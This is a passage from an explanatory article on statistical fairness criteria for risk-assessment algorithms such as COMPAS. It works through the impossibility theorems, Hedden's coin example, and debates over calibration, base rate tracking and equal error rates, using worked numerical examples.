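Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

The last two factors are the same in both groups. The first, the odds of rearrest, is four times as high in group A, so the false positive rate is four times as high too. A developer can remove that gap only by changing the predictive value or the false negative rate in at least one group.

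The earlier remedy, wrongly flagging 120 more people in group B, lowers the predictive value there from 80% to 50%. The court could instead leave group B alone and flag only a quarter of the high scorers in group A, chosen at random. It would then flag 125 people in group A, 25 of them wrongly, which gives a false positive rate of 5% and keeps the predictive value at 80%. But it would miss 400 of the 500 people in group A whom the police would rearrest, so the false negative rate would be 80% in group A and 20% in group B.

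Equal base rates remove the problem, because the first factor is then the same for both groups. Perfect prediction also removes it, but for these three measures a tool only has to avoid false positives. Writers often present equal base rates and perfect prediction as the only exceptions. Suppose a tool flagged 80% of the people with a rearrest in each group and nobody else. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 0%, a false negative rate of 20% and a predictive value of 100%. However, 83% of unflagged people in group A would have no rearrest, compared with 95% in group B.

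Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS. At ProPublica's threshold and every higher one, the tool's predictive values were roughly equal for Black and white defendants, but its error rates were not. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, some inequality in error rates was unavoidable. Based on ProPublica's counts, if COMPAS had had identical predictive values and false negative rates for both races, the base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the base rates account for much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica reported. The rest arose mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again (72%, compared with 52% of the white defendants who were).

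The gap in false positive rates follows from arithmetic, but it still matters to people in the group with the higher rate. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives flagged people a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds a year in the made-up court, people in group A who would not reoffend serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B.

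### The theorem for scores

The conflict also arises when people are given scores instead of flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet calibration within groups and the two balance conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

1. Take a group of N people with base rate p. By calibration, a share s of the people with score s have a rearrest, so the number of rearrests among them equals the sum of their scores. Adding up over all the scores, the group's total score is pN.
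2. Let y be the average score of people with a rearrest and x the average score of people without one. The total score is then also (1 − p)N × x + pN × y.
3. Setting the two totals equal, dividing by N and rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).
4. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs as well, and the equation can hold in both groups only if 1 − y is zero. In that case x is zero too.
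5. Scores lie between 0 and 1. An average of 1 therefore means that everyone with a rearrest has a score of exactly 1, and an average of 0 means that everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

The made-up court satisfies the equation in step 3 with different averages in the two groups. In group A, 0.32 = 1 × (1 − 0.68), and in group B, 0.0875 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.65).

Neither exception helps much in practice. Perfect prediction is very unlikely, given the evidence on how predictable people are. If the base rates are equal, a developer can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score is useless, and a more informative one may still fail to meet them. Hedden uses a coin-flip example to show that a calibrated score can violate both balance conditions even when the base rates are equal.

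The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's estimates, whether or not the person or program knows which group someone belongs to. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the situation must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates as the violations of the three conditions shrink towards zero.

Equal selection rates conflict with both of the other families. By step 1, calibration fixes each group's average score at its base rate, so different base rates mean different average scores. The conflict with equal error rates concerns the share of a group whom the tool flags, which is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is:

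(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

After the 120 extra flags, both groups in the made-up court have error rates of 20%. The tool flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The gap closes only if 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the tool flags people with a rearrest as often as people without one. Smola and Smola prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one can satisfy any two of the three families.

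### An equation for partial unfairness

Real tools violate several criteria to some degree, and a theorem about exact equality says little about how large the violations must be. Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation that does. It applies to any score that predicts a yes-or-no outcome and is calibrated for the population as a whole:

error imbalance + miscalibration = Brier score × gap in group shares

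Error imbalance is the weighted sum, across outcomes, of the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the weighted sum, across scores, of the difference between the groups' actual rearrest rates among people with the same score. The weight of each outcome or score is the share of the population that has it, multiplied by group A's share of those people and by group B's share of them. The gap in group shares is group A's share of the people who were rearrested minus its share of the people who were not.

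Suppose the court's tool gives 0.8 to everyone it flags and 0.108 to everyone else, in both groups. The left side then has two parts that are not zero:

- Among people with no rearrest, the average score is 0.246 in group A and 0.142 in group B. These people make up 65% of the population, and 38.5% of them are in group A, so the weight is 0.65 × 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.154. The error imbalance is 0.104 × 0.154 = 0.0160.
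- Among unflagged people, the rearrest rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. They also number 1,300, with 500 from group A, so the weight is again 0.154. The miscalibration is 0.15 × 0.154 = 0.0231.

People with a rearrest have the same average score in both groups, and flagged people have the same rearrest rate, so neither adds anything to the left side, which totals 0.0391. On the right side, the Brier score is 0.1185. Group A includes 500 of the 700 people with a rearrest (0.7143) and 500 of the 1,300 without one (0.3846). The difference between these shares is 0.3297, and 0.1185 × 0.3297 is also 0.0391.

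Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget. The next table shows what happens to this budget when the court keeps the same people and changes only the scores.

| Scores | Brier score | Error imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 if flagged, otherwise 0.108 | 0.1185 | 0.0160 | 0.0231 | 0.0391 |
| 0.8 if flagged, otherwise 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B | 0.1150 | 0.0379 | 0 | 0.0379 |
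| 0.35 for everyone | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.0750 | 0.0750 |

Giving the two groups separate low scores removes all the miscalibration but more than doubles the error imbalance. If everyone gets the same score, the error imbalance disappears, but total unfairness nearly doubles because the score predicts so badly. Elzayn and Goldin saw the same pattern when they applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data. Those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and the total grew as accuracy fell.

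A low total can be misleading, though, because it is a net figure. If a tool gives group A higher scores among people who were rearrested and group B higher scores among people who were not, the two imbalances partly cancel. The weights also shrink when one group is small, so a tool could treat a 1% minority very badly and add almost nothing to the total. Elzayn and Goldin present their equation as a description of what is possible, and it does not determine which kind of unfairness a court should prefer.

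### Why the list of criteria never ends

Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness in their sense of the word, so a regulator could not guarantee it by certifying only tools that pass a fixed list. They allow any quantity that depends on a person's data to define a criterion, which holds if the quantity has the same average in every group. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 for flagged people and 0 for everyone else.

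The geometric proof represents the whole difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and holds if that distance is zero. If the groups' data differ in any way, the arrow has some length. A finite checklist covers only finitely many directions, so if every criterion on it holds, the arrow must extend in a direction the checklist does not cover. A new criterion that measures along the arrow itself will then fail. For example, two groups of defendants can have the same average number of prior convictions when everyone in one group has two, while half of the other group have none and half have four. Comparing the shares with more than three would reveal this difference, but two groups could match on both measures and still differ in some other respect.

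Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal. But it relies on a demanding definition of fairness, which requires the two groups' data to have the same distribution. If the distributions were the same, every tool that ignored group membership would satisfy every such criterion, and Smola and Smola infer that unfairness originates in the data and not in the algorithm. This standard seems too strong, because it counts an age difference between two groups of borrowers as unfairness even if the lender's tool ignores age. The theorem shows that a finite checklist cannot prove that two groups are alike, but proving that is different from proving that a tool treats them fairly.

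Smola and Smola acknowledge that finitely many checks may be enough to certify a restricted class of criteria, and that their framework leaves out criteria that concern individuals or causes. The practical effect can also be small. On the COMPAS data, once they had satisfied the two mathematically best criteria, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure.

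The choice of groups raises a similar difficulty, because a tool can have equal false positive rates by race and by sex but very different rates for combinations of the two. Suppose the rate is 10% for Black women and white men and 30% for Black men and white women, with equal numbers of people who are not rearrested in all four groups. The rate is then 20% for each race and 20% for each sex. Stewart shows that this can happen with several of the standard criteria, and that removing a form of bias for one way of dividing people can make it impossible to remove the same bias for another.

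### Accepting small gaps

Exact equality may be unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and Stoyanovich (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can satisfy several of the criteria at once if the criteria are relaxed slightly. According to Elzayn and Goldin, who summarise the work, the room to satisfy several criteria together tends to grow as models predict better, as their own equation implies.

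With the base rates in ProPublica's data, Chouldechova's equation allows a tool to have predictive values of 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, false negative rates of 40% and 35%, and false positive rates of 34% and 28%. The largest of these gaps is about six percentage points, whereas the error rates of COMPAS differed between the groups by 21 and 20 points. The equation shows that these figures are consistent with one another, but not that anyone could build such a tool.

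This approach becomes harder as base rates move apart. Smola and Smola prove a limit for tools that aim at both equal selection rates and equal error rates. The limit applies to a tool's usefulness, measured as the share of rearrested people it flags minus the share of other people it flags. This difference cannot exceed the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger of the two gaps in error rates, divided by the gap in base rates. If the made-up court tolerated gaps of five percentage points in selection rates and in error rates, the limit would be 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percentage points. Its present tool achieves 60 points in group A and 75 in group B.

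Small gaps are also hard to measure. In a group with only 20 people who were not rearrested, one more false positive raises the false positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that audits with a fixed tolerance often detect violations that are mostly noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

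### Weakening the criteria

Another response is to replace one of the conflicting criteria with a weaker one, but several attempts have failed. For example, base rate tracking requires only that a tool overstate or understate each group's average risk by the same amount, yet it still conflicts with balance unless the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Predictive equity does a little better, because a score can satisfy both it and balance by giving 0.8 to everyone with a rearrest and 0.75 to everyone else. However, a tool that could assign those scores could already distinguish the two kinds of people without error.

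Nielsen and Stewart propose a criterion called spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffend and every member has a score above 0.25, the tool exaggerates the group's risk, and one can see this without comparing it to other groups. Calibration implies spanning, and spanning is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

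Spanning rules out very little. Suppose the made-up court adds its 120 wrong flags in group B and gives 0.8 to everyone it flags and 0.1 to everyone else. The error rates are equal, and the scores satisfy spanning because both base rates, 0.5 and 0.2, lie between 0.1 and 0.8. Yet 320 people in group B now have a score of 0.8 when the police would rearrest only half of them. Nielsen and Stewart do not claim that spanning is sufficient for fairness, and they argue that developers could not easily exploit it, because a tool that spread its scores haphazardly would probably have unequal error rates. But this argument relies almost entirely on equal error rates to rule out unfair tools, since any tool with a wide enough range of scores satisfies spanning.

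A more promising idea is to apply the criteria at different stages. Elzayn and Goldin cite Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that calibrated scores can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions based on them. The made-up court could keep its calibrated scores and, in group B, flag a random 96% of high scorers and a random 16% of low scorers. The error rates would then be exactly 20% in both groups. However, only half of the flags in group B would be correct, so the conflict with equal predictive value remains. The court would also flag 128 people in group B despite their scores of 0.05, because of their group and a random draw.

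### Changing what the tool predicts or what people do

The theorems above concern yes-or-no outcomes, but Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and the true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for those who won't. One group makes up 90% of the borrowers in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and within each half repayment has the same distribution in both groups. Average repayment is 70% in that group and 30% in the other. Yet the predictions are calibrated within both groups, and borrowers who repay the same share get the same prediction whatever their group.

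This works because the groups differ only in the one respect that the lender can observe. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns when one group's share of the borrowers rises or falls steadily with the amount repaid and two borrowers' predictions never differ by more than their outcomes do. The example breaks the second condition, because borrowers who repay 49% and 51% receive predictions of 25% and 75%. The conflict also returns when the lender asks a yes-or-no question that it cannot answer perfectly, such as whether someone will repay at least 80%.

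The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, but some people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying tax, knowing that an algorithm will judge them. Someone complies if the cost is no greater than the value of a favourable decision multiplied by how much complying improves the chance of getting one. An institution can first equalise the error rates by using a separate, partly random rule for each group, then adjust the rewards or penalties until both groups comply at the same rate. The compliance rates are the base rates, so the predictive values are then equal too.

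The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Suppose complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 60 percentage points, and costs everyone in one group one unit more than their counterparts in the other. The two groups will then comply at the same rate only if a favourable decision is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67, units more to the group with higher costs. Penn and Patty prove that the stakes, meaning the value of a favourable decision, must differ whenever one group's costs are higher across the board. In other cases equal stakes can suffice, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. The model fits tax or benefit rules better than medical diagnosis or a defendant's past record, which nobody can change in response to an algorithm.

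### Conflicting statistics and the possibility of fairness

Some writers have concluded from the theorems that fair prediction is impossible. Hedden quotes Johnson as saying that no program is unbiased and Mayson as saying that race neutrality is unattainable. The theorems show that fair prediction is impossible only if a fair tool must meet all the conflicting criteria.

Green and Hu, in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to the thinking behind that premise. They argue that machine learning will be ill-suited to political and ethical questions as long as it conceives of fairness in terms of statistical metrics and treats historical data as a neutral record. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes the supposed impossibility as an incompatibility between mathematical definitions. If fairness is not a matter of matching statistics, a proof that the statistics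 cannot match does not show that fair decisions are impossible.

That is correct as a point of logic, and accepting it doesn't require giving up on statistics. Chouldechova, who proved one of the results, also calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The criteria don't conflict for someone who thinks only one of them matters, while someone who thinks two matter, but neither is absolute, faces a hard choice and may still make it fairly.

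Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, some measure will always show a disparity between the groups, whether a program or a person made the predictions. A disparity in one measure therefore does not by itself prove that a tool is unfair. A critic also has to explain why that measure is the one that matters in the case at hand.

The base rates are also worth checking, because they describe the label, which may differ from the target. In the earlier example of uneven policing, the two groups had different base rates for rearrest but the same base rate for reoffending. A court in that example would have to choose between the criteria if it predicted rearrest, but not if it could observe reoffending directly.

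## Calibration within groups: the same score with the same meaning

The impossibility theorems do not show which of the conflicting criteria fairness requires, if any. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden tests eleven criteria against an imaginary case in which the algorithm is plainly fair, and concludes that fairness requires none of them except, perhaps, calibration within groups. If he is right, the researchers who compared rearrest rates at each COMPAS risk level used the right kind of measure, and ProPublica did not.

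### People, coins and rooms

Everyone in a population receives a biased coin at random, with a label that gives its exact chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. Everyone will toss their coin once, and an algorithm has to predict who will get heads. It reads each label, gives the person that number as their score, and flags everyone with a score above 0.5. The argument then has four steps:

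1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The label-reading algorithm is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, and the only feature it uses is clearly relevant and has nothing to do with which room a person is in. It is also the best possible predictor.
3. This algorithm can violate every criterion except calibration within groups, even when the rooms have equal base rates.
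4. Fairness therefore requires none of the other ten criteria.

To establish the third step, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125 in room A. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions, 9 + 1 = 10 people in room A get heads, and 6 + 4 = 10 people in room B do.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
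|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Share of unflagged people with tails | 7 of 8 = 87.5% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Average score, people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
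| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Number flagged ÷ number with heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Every measure except the base rate differs between the rooms. Room A's coins are mostly clear cases, while all of room B's are close calls, so even the best algorithm makes more mistakes in room B. Economists call this infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so it depends on how many clear cases the group contains as well as on how the algorithm treats each person. The scores are still calibrated in both rooms because each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads.

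Hedden also gives a version without coins, which randomly assigns people to two rooms and uses any algorithm whose scores match their real probabilities of reoffending. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room, even if the features it relies on result from an unjust society.

### Whether the example carries over to people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the result for coins but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, or by tossing a thousand similar coins once each. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so tools like COMPAS estimate a person's risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. If a car insurer sets a driver's premium using the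 records of other people of the same age and sex, the driver pays for accidents that strangers caused, which would not happen if the premium were based only on the driver's own record.

They argue that judging someone from other people's data fails to treat that person as an individual, which is wrong unless something outweighs it. A large benefit, such as preventing more serious crimes, might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equal error rates could make that harm proportionate. Fairness might then require equal error rates of COMPAS, although it does not require them of the algorithm that reads coins.

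The philosopher Frederick Schauer has questioned the distinction between judging people by their own records and judging them by other people's, because both rely on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalising from one person's history is still different from generalising from the histories of others. Even if they are right, their argument shows only that fairness might require equal error rates, which is all they claim. It also does little against the version without coins, where the algorithm may have learned everything from other people's data but still treats nobody unjustly because of their room.

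A better objection is that random rooms are unlike social groups. Hedden concedes that nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and that rooms do not influence what coins people have, whereas race affects both people's lives and the data about them. He also concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar spreads of risk than his two rooms. He replies that a single counterexample, however artificial, refutes a claim about what fairness always requires. That is correct, but supporters of equal error rates can make the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates between groups with a history of unequal treatment. The coin example does not refute that claim, though its supporters now need an argument for it that does not also imply that the label-reading algorithm is unfair.

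If the 40 people were assigned at random to two rooms of 20, the odds against this exact division would be about 138 billion to one, but the argument requires only that it be possible. A large gap between two large groups still needs an explanation, because luck is unlikely to be the cause. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, for example a sign that an algorithm is using group membership, without being unfair in itself.

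Hedden holds that the algorithm would not be unfair to anyone because of their room even if payoffs depended on the coin predictions, and that which room loses more depends on the payoffs. If the organisers fine people $100 for every wrong flag, room A pays $300 in total and room B pays $400. If they fine everyone who is flagged, room A pays $1,200 and room B pays $1,000. Hedden also suggests that a belief can wrong someone without leading to a bad decision. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a club when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Arguably, her assumption was objectionable regardless of how she acted on it.

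When a fair prediction leads to an unfair decision, Hedden recommends changing the decision, or the society around it, before changing the algorithm. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners than to scrap it. A government could respond to the effects of fair risk scores with criminal justice reform, reparations or different thresholds for different groups. He admits that such measures may be politically impossible, and that a company selling an algorithm cannot enact them. He thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of the harm it does.

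### What a score is supposed to mean

The coin example leaves open whether fairness requires calibration. The argument for requiring it is that a calibrated score means the same thing in every group, so a judge can interpret it without knowing the defendant's group. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman agrees in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive accuracy gives a score the same meaning for each group, but she thinks this mainly concerns what to believe, not how to act. Hedden thinks that a difference in meaning amounts to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only the weaker version of calibration, since matching the score to the actual rate is a matter of accuracy.

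Calibration sometimes requires an algorithm to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give a real example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a future violent crime, so a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have therefore adopted separate tools for men and women. Hedden would keep calibration if he had to choose between it and ignoring group membership.

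Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot make the same score mean the same thing across groups, as it is supposed to, because everyone belongs to many groups. Hu imagines eight equally large sets of people who all score 8 out of 10 and have the following actual rates of the predicted outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
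| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average in every row is 80%, so the tool is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, the same score corresponds to 80% among white people or among 20-year-olds, 67.5% among women, and 70% among 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race does not show which of these numbers is right for her.

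This is the reference class problem, which philosophers trace to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Hu argues that the usual defence of calibration assumes a solution to this problem without offering one. To conclude from calibration by race that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8, one must assume that race is the right basis for judging both of them and that nothing else about them is relevant. Someone with a general method for finding each person's correct reference class could look up the probability directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

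The coin example hides this problem because each person in it has only a coin and a room. The coin's label gives its chance of landing heads, so no other fact about the person could improve the prediction. With a real risk score, some further fact about the person could always improve the prediction.

Defenders of calibration can reply that it protects groups on average, not individuals. Hu responds that this is little comfort to the person being scored. Defenders can also argue, with Hedden, that calibration protects people from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group. Hu answers that an algorithm combines many features, so no statistic can show that it misjudged someone as a woman rather than, say, as a 20-year-old.

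Hu's argument shows that calibrated scores need not mean the same thing for everyone, but calibration remains useful as a test. Hu accepts that if a score corresponds to different outcome rates for Black and white defendants, some people with that score must have different probabilities of the outcome. Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Hu leaves open whether calibration can be justified in another way, such as by helping to detect other kinds of unfairness.

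### Calibrating for more groups at once

Multicalibration, a method from computer science, partly answers Hu's objection. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including combinations such as young white women. One way to achieve it is to find a group in which a score does not match the actual rate, correct the score for that group, and repeat until no sizeable mismatch remains.

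In Hu's example, one might start by giving men a score of 0.925 and women 0.675. That fixes calibration by sex but breaks it by race, because 0.925 corresponds to a rate of 90% for Black men and 95% for white men. Giving each combination of race and sex its own score fixes this but breaks calibration by age. With this approach, the corrections end only when each of the eight combinations of race, sex and age has a score that matches its own rate. Each step improves the predictions, so the corrections are worthwhile even if fairness does not require them.

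Emily would then have a score of 0.7, but she also has a job, a neighbourhood and a family, and any of these might be relevant. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group, since one could always define a group of the people the tool got wrong. Requiring this seems too strict, because nobody can identify such a group before the outcomes are known. But Hu's table uses only race, age and sex, all of which a court would usually know. Multicalibration requires calibration within each group on a list, and someone still has to decide which groups to include and find enough people in each to measure the rates.

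### Tracking base rates instead

The philosopher Benjamin Eva rejects calibration for a different reason and proposes base rate tracking in its place. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states the criterion as follows:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate of A − base rate of B

This criterion lets an algorithm treat groups differently only as far as they really differ. The made-up court's tool violates it if everyone it flags gets a score of 0.8 and everyone else gets 0.108. The average scores are then 0.454 in group A and 0.246 in group B, a difference of about 21 percentage points, while the base rates differ by 30. The tool therefore understates group A's risk and overstates group B's. If the people it doesn't flag instead get 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B, the average scores match the base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and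 the criterion holds.

Calibration within groups implies base rate tracking. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reverse does not hold. In its example, two groups of three people have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and the tool gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2. The tool overstates the risk of both groups by 1/6, so it satisfies base rate tracking but not calibration. It would fail base rate tracking if the criterion compared ratios instead of differences, since the average score is 1.25 times the base rate in the first group and 1.5 times in the second. Eva does not choose between the ratio and difference versions.

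Eva's own counterexample targets the weaker version of calibration. Hu reproduces the case, in which an algorithm scores drivers by credit rating alone and the four sets of drivers are equally large.

| Drivers | Score | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

At a score of 5%, young drivers have a higher actual rate than old drivers, but at a score of 10% they have a lower one. Both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an actual rate of 3.75%. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to young and old drivers because the discrepancies cancel out. Hu disagrees. Young drivers with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit, although credit is unrelated to their risk. Old drivers with good credit get the same score as riskier young drivers, and the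 algorithm's leniency towards old drivers with bad credit hardly helps them.

Hu has the stronger argument, because averages can hide much worse problems. If the made-up court swapped its scores in group A, giving 0.2 to the 500 people it flags and 0.8 to the 500 it does not, the average would still be 0.5. Base rate tracking would hold even though the scores were backwards. Base rate tracking might still be necessary for fairness, as Eva claims, but it cannot be enough. It does seem to reveal something that calibration misses in practice, because *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports that COMPAS satisfies the weaker version of calibration but departs from base rate tracking.

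The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether base rate tracking is necessary for fairness. The rule prohibits scores that understate the difference between groups as well as scores that exaggerate it, yet fairness sometimes seems to require ignoring real differences. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and many people would find it unfair to search only the riskier passengers. This example counts against the idea that groups with different risks must be treated differently. It is weaker evidence against a rule about scores, because an airport could estimate every passenger's risk correctly and still scan everyone. As a counterexample to any general rule of ignoring differences, Eva points out that it would be plainly unfair to predict that women reoffend as often as men if they reoffend much less.

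### When miscalibration harms someone

Whether calibration is a moral requirement may depend on who uses the scores. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) define unfairness as a form of discrimination in which people are treated worse because they belong to a socially important group, either through a practice that leaves the group worse off or out of hostility or contempt. They then compare two cases.

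In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender whose scores are supposed to be the probability that they will enjoy a film. A good film is worth 1, a bad one −1, and staying away 0. If someone has a probability p of enjoying a film, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it makes sense to watch when p is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance for Ann and a 40% chance for Bob, Ann gains 0.6 on average from each film with that score, while Bob loses 0.2. Bob would have done better to stay away, but he had no way of knowing. Loi and Heitz conclude that the recommender discriminates against men. Equal error rates would not prevent this. Men and women might be wrongly advised to watch equally often, but if the men had a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women a 40% chance, men would lose 0.8 on average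 and women 0.2.

In the other case, a judge decides on parole using flags that have equal error rates for men and women. The base rates differ, so a flag cannot be equally reliable for both sexes. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend then suffer the same average harm, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate, even though the flags are not calibrated.

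The contrast is useful, but the second conclusion depends on which people are counted. After the 120 extra flags in the made-up court, both groups have a false positive rate of 20%. The court wrongly detains 100 of the 1,000 people in group A and 160 of the 1,000 in group B, because more people in group B would have stayed out of trouble. The average harm is equal among people who would have stayed out of trouble, but across the whole group it is higher in B. Loi and Heitz also note that miscalibration might be unfair under another definition of fairness, or wrong for other reasons.

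### The lender who ignores individual records

Calibration is not sufficient for fairness, even if it is necessary. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk scores on applicants' neighbourhoods and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If majority and minority applicants default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants.

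Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans in the north of a city, 800 from the majority and 200 from the minority. Another 1,000 apply in the south, where the numbers are reversed. Across the city, 5% of applicants with good credit records would default, as would 55% of those with poor records. In the north, 90% of each group have good records, compared with 50% in the south. The default rate for both groups is therefore 10% in the north and 30% in the south. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is below 20%.

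| Result | Scores based on neighbourhood | Scores based on credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to majority applicants | 800 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 |
| Loans to minority applicants | 200 of 1,000 | 580 of 1,000 |
| Minority applicants with good records refused | 400 of 580 | 0 of 580 |
| Defaults | 100 of 1,000 loans | 70 of 1,400 loans |

Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, but scoring by neighbourhood shuts out most creditworthy minority applicants and leaves the bank with fewer loans and more defaults. A bank might accept that loss because it wants to exclude minority customers, as in the illegal practice of redlining. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that an inexperienced designer could produce similar results by accident. An auditor who had data only on race and neighbourhood would find nothing wrong. Multicalibration would expose the problem if the groups checked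 included people with good records, because southerners with good records have a score of 0.3 but a default rate of 5%.

Ignoring information can also favour a group. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), 20% of both white and Black defendants reoffend, but the tool labels every white defendant average risk. The label is accurate for white defendants as a whole. But if the court detains only people rated above average, it releases every white defendant, however dangerous, and jails the riskier Black defendants. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes a similar problem in lending. Suppose a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment and can predict perfectly for one group, but gives everyone in the other group that group's average of 60%. The lender will then refuse the whole second group, although most of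 its members would repay.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. The resulting scores will usually be calibrated, but in their view calibration is incidental to the policy's appeal. Their standard also explains better than calibration does why Hedden's label-reading algorithm seems fair. An algorithm that read the labels in room A but gave everyone in room B a score of 0.5 would be calibrated in both rooms, but the people in room B could reasonably object that it had not read their labels.

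## Equal error rates across groups

Among people who would stay out of trouble, the made-up court wrongly flags those in group A at four times the rate of those in group B, even though its estimates are accurate and it uses the same threshold for both groups. ProPublica complained of this kind of disparity on behalf of Black defendants in Broward County, and it is the main reason for wanting equal error rates.

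### Whether the complaint is sound

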